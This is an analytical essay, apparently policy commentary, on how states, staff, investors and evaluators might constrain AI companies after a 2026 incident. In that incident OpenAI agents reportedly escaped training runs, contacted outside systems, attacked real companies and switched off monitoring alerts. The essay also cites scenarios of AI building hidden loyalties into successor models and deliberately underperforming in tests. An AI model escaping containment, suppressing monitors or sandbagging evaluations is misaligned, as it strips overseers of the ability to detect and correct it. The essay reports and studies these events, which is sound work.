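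OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped again during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but did not stop the run, which continued for two hours until people intervened. A stock exchange's trading halt takes effect automatically, but OpenAI evidently had no equivalent for this run.

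The company then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, and would resume when it was confident in its safeguards. These pauses probably cost OpenAI more than any penalty California could win at $2,500 per violation. They show that insiders will sometimes stop expensive work without an order, but OpenAI chose when each pause began and what would end it.

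Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. The company promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, but the finding shows that the promised monitoring did not yet work reliably.

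The same people still decide whether OpenAI releases a model. Stokel-Walker explains that under the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and makes recommendations, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision, but it already had this power before the attack. Critics at *OpenAI Report Card* add that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before July.

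### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He had worked on AI standards for the US government, and he attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour they can check from outside.

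Christiano's statement may have helped outsiders more than his vote will, because a director's public statements give regulators evidence even if his colleagues outvote him. California's complaint against OpenAI quotes a sentence about a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in nearly the same words Christiano had used, and attributes it to current and former employees.

He and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, are directors of the Foundation only. He can ask for information, and both can argue for delaying a model. The Foundation's settlement with California's attorney general requires it to keep a second Foundation-only director. But the Foundation can choose the person, and a later appointee might know much less about AI safety.

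### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September Dario Amodei called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", although neither statement obliged anyone to act.

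An evaluator working inside a laboratory can notice things a company would never include in a report. An outsider whose only job was safety might, for example, have asked more questions about the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw in May. But Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, and cannot stop anything. They also want evaluators to be independent, neither paid by the laboratory nor under its authority.

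A laboratory that voluntarily gives an evaluator access can also withdraw it. This would embarrass the company if the evaluator could explain why it had left, but if the laboratory can forbid the evaluator to speak, it can end the arrangement quietly. OpenAI's old exit agreements show why the wording of an evaluator's confidentiality terms matters.

Competitors who want to slow down together also risk antitrust suits. Plaintiffs have already filed such suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Even if the suits fail, they could give a company a reason to abandon a joint promise.

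Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful about rules that start as voluntary agreements. They point out that banking supervision began by agreement with the banks before legislators made it binding. A similar law for AI would be easier to write if evaluators were already working inside AI companies and had some experience of what to look for.

### The investigations

Rob Bonta's investigation led to California's lawsuit in November, and other states also pressed OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, describes a group of 15 states that demanded an explanation. At least eight states were already suing over harm to people who use ChatGPT.

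On 14 October, the FTC formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He has also promised to enforce existing law strictly. Ferguson is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. The group is considering whether liability laws already cover the companies' conduct.

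Neither investigation has yet produced a binding term. If the FTC settled with OpenAI as it did with Facebook, the company could face decades of supervision by an agency that insiders cannot dismiss. A court in California could order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. Either outcome would impose conduct terms and may take years.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with Trump. They agreed to adopt internal controls on dangerous behaviour by their models, set up a team to check those controls, appoint an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the team and the auditor.

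The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on some dates.

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team and external auditor in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed |
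| Process for internal controls announced | 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | The signatories committed |
| Board committee meets to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim" to do this |

The accord's weakest wording applies to its only step on who holds power inside the companies. Even a committee that meets on time may change little. At Google and Meta, founders with super-voting shares can elect the directors from whom the committee is drawn, and Musk controls SpaceX in a similar way. OpenAI already had its Safety and Security Committee, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. The accord therefore adds the least independence at the companies where founders have the most control. The FTC's 2019 order did better because it barred Zuckerberg from dismissing Facebook's privacy committee on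 his own.

Relying on auditors poses a similar difficulty. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO* (2026)). Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but she is right to ask, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick an undemanding one unless somebody sets standards for auditors. California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, which may fill part of this gap.

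The accord could weaken the pressure for anything stronger. Trump described it as "self-policing" and had repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. Legislators who oppose new rules can now say that the companies have already agreed to audits. But Crowell & Moring point out that the accord could also help supporters of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes many of the same principles, because they can argue that the companies have already accepted them. A signatory that publicly claims to follow the accord but doesn't could also face a deception claim, like the one Bonta is making against OpenAI over its earlier assurances about safety.

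### How much the attack caused

Some of these changes would have come without the attack.

| Consequence | What had already begun | What the attack probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's appointment | A deadline of late October 2026 for a second Foundation-only director | Perhaps the choice of a safety researcher |
| White House accord | A presidential order in June for voluntary checks on new models | The timing, and more public pressure |
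| FTC investigation | The inquiry itself, according to Axios | Questions about safety incidents |
| Embedded evaluators | Worry about the pace of AI research | Evidence that laboratories miss serious problems |
| California's lawsuit | Regular meetings under the 2025 settlement | Nearly everything |
| Training pauses | Nothing known | Nearly everything |

Christiano's appointment is the best example of a change that looks like a response to scandal but was only partly one. He arrived about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline, and *OpenAI Report Card* calls the timing a public relations move. But the Foundation had to appoint somebody, and it did not have to pick a person who says publicly that the industry may lose control of AI. In July it had added two finance executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. The attack may have influenced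 the choice, though the committee might have wanted a safety expert anyway.

The government was also involved before the attack. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities. On 4 August officials met the leading companies to clear up confusion about how Washington would regulate such models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy. The proposal for outside checks was older still. The Biden administration negotiated voluntary safety commitments with similar companies in 2023, and California legislators proposed a register of AI auditors in 2025.

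As in John Kingdon's account of policy windows, the attack gave officials a reason to act on proposals that others had already written. It did not produce a new idea about who should control an AI company, and none of the main proposals under discussion in Washington would have changed the founders' votes.

Other events in the same weeks added to the pressure. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins, and one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Amodei's proposal was mainly about the speed of AI research, so he might have made it even without the attack. The attack's effect is clearest in the pauses, the disclosures and California's lawsuit, which followed directly from it.

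### Which concessions have lasted

| Concession | Kind | Who can undo it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge (2018) | Promise | Google | Dropped in February 2025 |
| Facebook's FTC order (2019) | Conduct | The FTC and the courts | In force, after alleged breaches |
| Release of OpenAI's former staff (2024) | Disclosure | Nobody, for people already released | Stands |
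| OpenAI's incident reports (2026) | Disclosure | OpenAI can stop publishing new ones | Continuing, but incomplete |
| OpenAI's training pauses (2026) | Promise | OpenAI | First pause ended after two weeks |
| Second Foundation-only director (2026) | Control | The Foundation, with the attorneys general watching | Filled |
| Embedded evaluators (2026) | Promise | Each laboratory | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI |
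| White House accord (2026) | Promise | Each signatory | First deadlines on 31 December |

Disclosures have lasted best in one sense, because a company cannot take back what people have already learned, such as what OpenAI reported about the attack or what Google's staff found out about Maven. A continuing duty to disclose is more fragile. According to California's complaint, OpenAI publicly reported far fewer incidents than it admitted to an official with a subpoena, and even he did not get details of all of them.

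Restrictions on a company's conduct have lasted when an agency or a court could enforce them. The FTC's order has bound Facebook for seven years, under both Trump and Biden. It limits what the company may do but leaves Zuckerberg the power to decide everything else, and alleged breaches of the order suggest that even those limits are imperfect.

Companies have kept their promises while they had little to lose by doing so. Google kept its pledge for more than six years before dropping it, and gave up a chance at a very large contract in the first year, so early compliance tells us little about how long a promise will last. The accord is two months old, and the companies have not yet had to give up anything to follow it.

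Changes of control are the rarest result. The only one in the table is a single seat out of 11, and OpenAI was already obliged to the attorneys general to make that change before the attack. Uber's investors did take votes from Travis Kalanick, a founder, after a series of scandals, but he held only 16% of the votes and needed the investors' money. Outsiders had no such leverage in the scandals at Google, Meta or OpenAI. Page and Brin at Google and Zuckerberg at Meta held voting majorities, and OpenAI had no shareholders who could replace its board.

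Outsiders who want the 2026 incident to produce more than promises therefore need a law, a court order or a settlement while the companies are still under pressure. The Super Intelligence Force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation, by about the start of February 2027. The first auditors should have started work by then, and before Congress decides on the FRONTIER Act, it will be able to see whether the companies met their own deadlines.

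## Will outsiders still have leverage once AI companies are more powerful?

People who plan to win limits on AI companies after the next crisis assume that the companies will still need something from outsiders then. The companies now need researchers, money and government cooperation. Better AI could reduce each of these needs, and faster progress could leave outsiders too little time to use any remaining leverage.

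### When AI can do the researchers' work

OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Training a leading model takes people who can manage tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Brookings' *Researchers united* explains that a company cannot quickly hire more of them because their doctorates take years. The few who exist therefore have unusual influence over their employers.

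Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, expect AI to end that influence. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order. An AI company relies on its staff in the same way. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people help build each major model, so if someone tried to make it serve one person's interests, others might notice and report it. He thinks AI research will be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because automating it is so lucrative and AI developers know that work best. If the AI workers simply follow instructions, one person at the top could then direct the development of the next model without anyone else's cooperation.

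Executives could reach this point without planning to. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The system would later obey an order to build a hidden loyalty into its successor, because the order is unethical but not illegal. Davidson adds that an executive with enough access could run a secret project of this kind while employees kept supervising the rest of the work. Staff could therefore lose the power to stop executives while still employed.

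Outsiders' leverage may rise before it falls. If a walkout stops a laboratory's research, for example, the company loses the value of a month's progress for each month it takes to replace the people who left.

| Stage | Value of a month's progress | Months needed to replace the staff | Loss from a walkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a little | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| AI writes most of the code | 40 | 9 | 360 |
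| AI does most of the research | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| AI does all of it | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The loss triples while AI makes the researchers more productive, and then disappears. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in May 2026 that researchers should use their power while they have it, because succeeding at their work would end it. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that safety researchers could stop being scarce within 12 to 18 months. It also raises the possibility that companies fund safety research mainly to please their star researchers in other areas, in which case safety staff have little leverage of their own to lose.

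Most of the evidence on how near this is comes from the companies themselves. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase. But writing code is only part of research, and somebody still has to choose the experiments and judge the results. Lovely noted growing talk that AI could fully automate AI research in 2026, but he expected it to take longer.

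Anthropic's headcount doesn't settle the question either. According to thezvi, the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and $35 billion of revenue over the previous 12 months, or $6.6 million per employee. A company that earns this much per person may lose a lot when someone leaves, but it also needs few people.

Forethought's argument about staff depends on AI workers being obedient. In his interview, Davidson assumed that developers had largely solved the problem of AI systems pursuing aims of their own. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 show that developers have not. While such failures continue, executives need people to check the AI's work. On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei said its staff would have to spend more of their effort on "double- and triple-checking" that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO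 vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

People who check an AI company's work have leverage only if the work stops when they refuse to approve it. Forethought recommends that separate human teams control different stages of development even after AI could do everything, and that employees keep their influence after they become replaceable. Insiders would have little reason to accept this once a walkout no longer hurt them. Staff who want such a rule would therefore do better to ask for it soon. This is a good argument for setting rules early, even at older companies.

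### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing even though all would be better off if everyone held back.

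The signatories wanted the option to slow down, not an immediate pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they disagreed with one another. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects some of their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague supported the letter but opposed stopping. thezvi also reproduced Andrew Trask's count of signatures, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

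| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are far below the 90% of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023, and the 2026 signatories made no threat. Their letter also did not challenge insiders, since Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories listed that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had signed anonymously. Some may have feared their employers, though others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

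Staff had much less success in 2026 when executives disagreed with them. Lovely describes a letter in which nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 OpenAI employees opposed the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees later asked Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified work. Google still signed an agreement with the Pentagon for "any lawful use".

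DeepMind's British staff voted to form a union, the first at a leading AI company. They want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. If Google refuses, they may hold "research strikes", in which researchers keep up routine work but stop making significant improvements to products such as Google's Gemini models. This tactic works only if no one else can make those improvements. It could work well now but would fail against a company whose AI could make them.

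The July letter did help outsiders in another way, because politicians could cite it as a warning from the people who build the technology. A week later, in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, endorsed the letter and called for mandatory rules. Staff who are too weak to overrule their employers can still give governments evidence, as long as people remain inside the companies to see what happens there.

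### A company with money needs investors less

SoftBank could threaten OpenAI in 2025 because OpenAI needed its money. Anthropic is now in a much stronger position. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. In November it sold shares to the public, which Hindustan Times expected to bring in about $79.4 billion, and sold another $26 billion privately to six technology companies. These sums total about $237 billion.

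Revenue also reduces AI companies' need for investors. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, but that loss is small compared with its cash. Threatening to withhold money would give an investor little leverage over a company in this position.

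However, Anthropic has also committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Its cash covers more than three times the roughly $70 billion due within a year, but only about a quarter of the total. The remaining $658 billion equals nearly ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, before any other costs. If Anthropic keeps growing, it may never have to ask investors for another concession. If growth stalls, it will badly need investors, and they will be able to make demands again.

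OpenAI depends more on outside money than Anthropic does. Its losses deepened while Anthropic made a small profit, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Outsiders therefore have more reason to watch OpenAI's next funding round and planned listing, although its investors have so far used their power to loosen limits.

As investors lose leverage, large customers and suppliers may gain some. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A bank or software company that fears an escaped AI agent could demand inspections before it renews a contract. Suppliers are less likely to ask for restraint. Nvidia, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, which were among the buyers in the private sale, profit when AI companies use more computing power.

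Financial independence also protects insiders from everyone else. On listing day Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as safety required and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He said the company's stronger finances increased its resolve to do the right thing. The same money would help a future chief executive resist a government that asked for more caution.

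### Governments as regulators and customers

In the summer of 2026 the US government showed that it could stop the release of an AI model. It suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls, Nolan reported, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Investors have never stopped a model in this way. But officials acted with few published rules, so companies and the public could hardly tell what would trigger the next suspension.

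The same administration had tried to punish Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use. A federal court ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A reckless company could use the courts in the same way to resist government pressure.

Governments may also come to need these companies too much to confront them. Lovely reported in May that Mythos's hacking abilities had made the federal government more dependent than ever on Anthropic, months after the Pentagon had labelled the company a risk. Hadshar, in a profile for 80,000 Hours, describes a much more extreme hypothetical scenario in which AI companies pay most federal taxes by 2032. When the president proposes blocking a merger between two of them, economic models from a council on which the leading company holds seats predict collapse, and the president quietly drops the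 proposal.

Governments can resist this dependence while several companies offer similar systems, because they can threaten to replace any one supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, seven other companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to supply AI for classified work. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall, because training costs are rising and the first company to automate its research might pull far ahead. That company might then be the only one with the expertise to inspect its own systems. 80,000 Hours notes that rivals could still catch up if automated research speeds up only briefly.

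### How long interventions take

Even outsiders with strong legal powers have needed many months to use them.

| Intervention | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's founder loses his extra votes | February 2017 to January 2018 | 11 months |
| The Federal Trade Commission settles with Facebook | March 2018 to July 2019 | 16 months |
| California's attorney general settles with OpenAI | To October 2025 | About 18 months |
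| Musk's federal suit reaches a verdict | August 2024 to May 2026 | 21 months |
| California sues OpenAI over the escaped agents | July to November 2026 | 4 months, with no ruling yet |

Some people inside the companies think little time is left. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, plausible "within the next two years". An 18-month process that began in December 2026 would end in June 2028, just before Wolfe's two years ran out. One investigation takes about a year or two, and Amodei wrote in his September essay that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure.

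Other forecasts allow far more time. 80,000 Hours cites leading AI researchers who give a 50% chance that AI will be able to automate all human tasks by 2047. By then, regulators could complete more than a dozen consecutive 18-month reviews. But AI could take over its own research well before it can do every human job, so progress could still accelerate early. In 2025, Forethought called it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years.

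When AI improves faster, it also changes more during a process of fixed length. If it improved three times as fast, an 18-month review would span as much change as four and a half years do now. At ten times the speed, the review would span as much as 15 years do now. 80,000 Hours worries that elections would then come too rarely to influence events.

A slow process hurts outsiders only if insiders can carry on in the meantime. The attorneys general's long review delayed OpenAI's restructuring, but OpenAI can keep training new models during California's lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop. A law requiring approval before certain kinds of training would let regulators delay research too.

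Building such a system takes time as well. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments that wait until the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They want governments to build capacity first and decide later how much to regulate. They recommend powers to collect information from developers, protection for employees who report risks, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the ability to test models before release. These measures would cost companies little, which should make them easier to pass before a crisis. But a regulator that can only monitor companies still needs a legislature to act when something goes wrong.

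### Danger has increased leverage so far

Advocates of later leverage can reply that outsiders gained power in 2026 as AI became more capable. Three years earlier, almost no official could have stopped a model's release. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked real companies, and two states have drawn up or strengthened rules for frontier developers. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), sponsors of the leading state laws called that summer's incidents a "warning shot". Moran reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

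Some forecasters also became more hopeful. After the July letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, substantially raised his estimate of the chance that society would choose a cautious path, though he called his numbers guesses.

This reply is right about the past two years, but the same progress has made control of these companies more valuable. In the year before Anthropic listed, its valuation roughly tripled and its founders tightened their control. Outsiders also gained leverage partly because the harm was visible and limited. They would have fewer chances to gain it over an AI company that avoided embarrassing accidents while pulling ahead of its rivals.

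### What to watch

| Source of leverage | Signs that it is rising | Signs that it is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers' refusal ends a contract or delays a model | Senior researchers leave and new models arrive on time |
| Investors and customers | A company has to raise money because revenue falls short of its computing bills | OpenAI starts to cover its costs from revenue |
| Governments | Agencies can switch suppliers within months | Agencies rely on one company and exempt it from rules |
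| Speed | Courts or regulators halt unsafe work within weeks | Cases still take years while new models arrive faster |

Anyone can follow Anthropic's finances now that it is listed. Staff leverage is harder to measure, because companies rarely say why a model was late and their figures on AI-written code do not show how many people they could do without. Outsiders would learn more if an evaluator inside a laboratory asked the laboratory to run a research project with a much smaller team and publish how far the AI got.

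The most worrying sign would be a widening gap between the models a company uses internally and the ones it sells, because rivals, regulators and customers would be judging the company by its weaker systems. Forethought warns that insiders might even have a model deliberately underperform in tests. Evaluators who see only released models could not detect this, so their access to unreleased models matters more than how many reports they publish.
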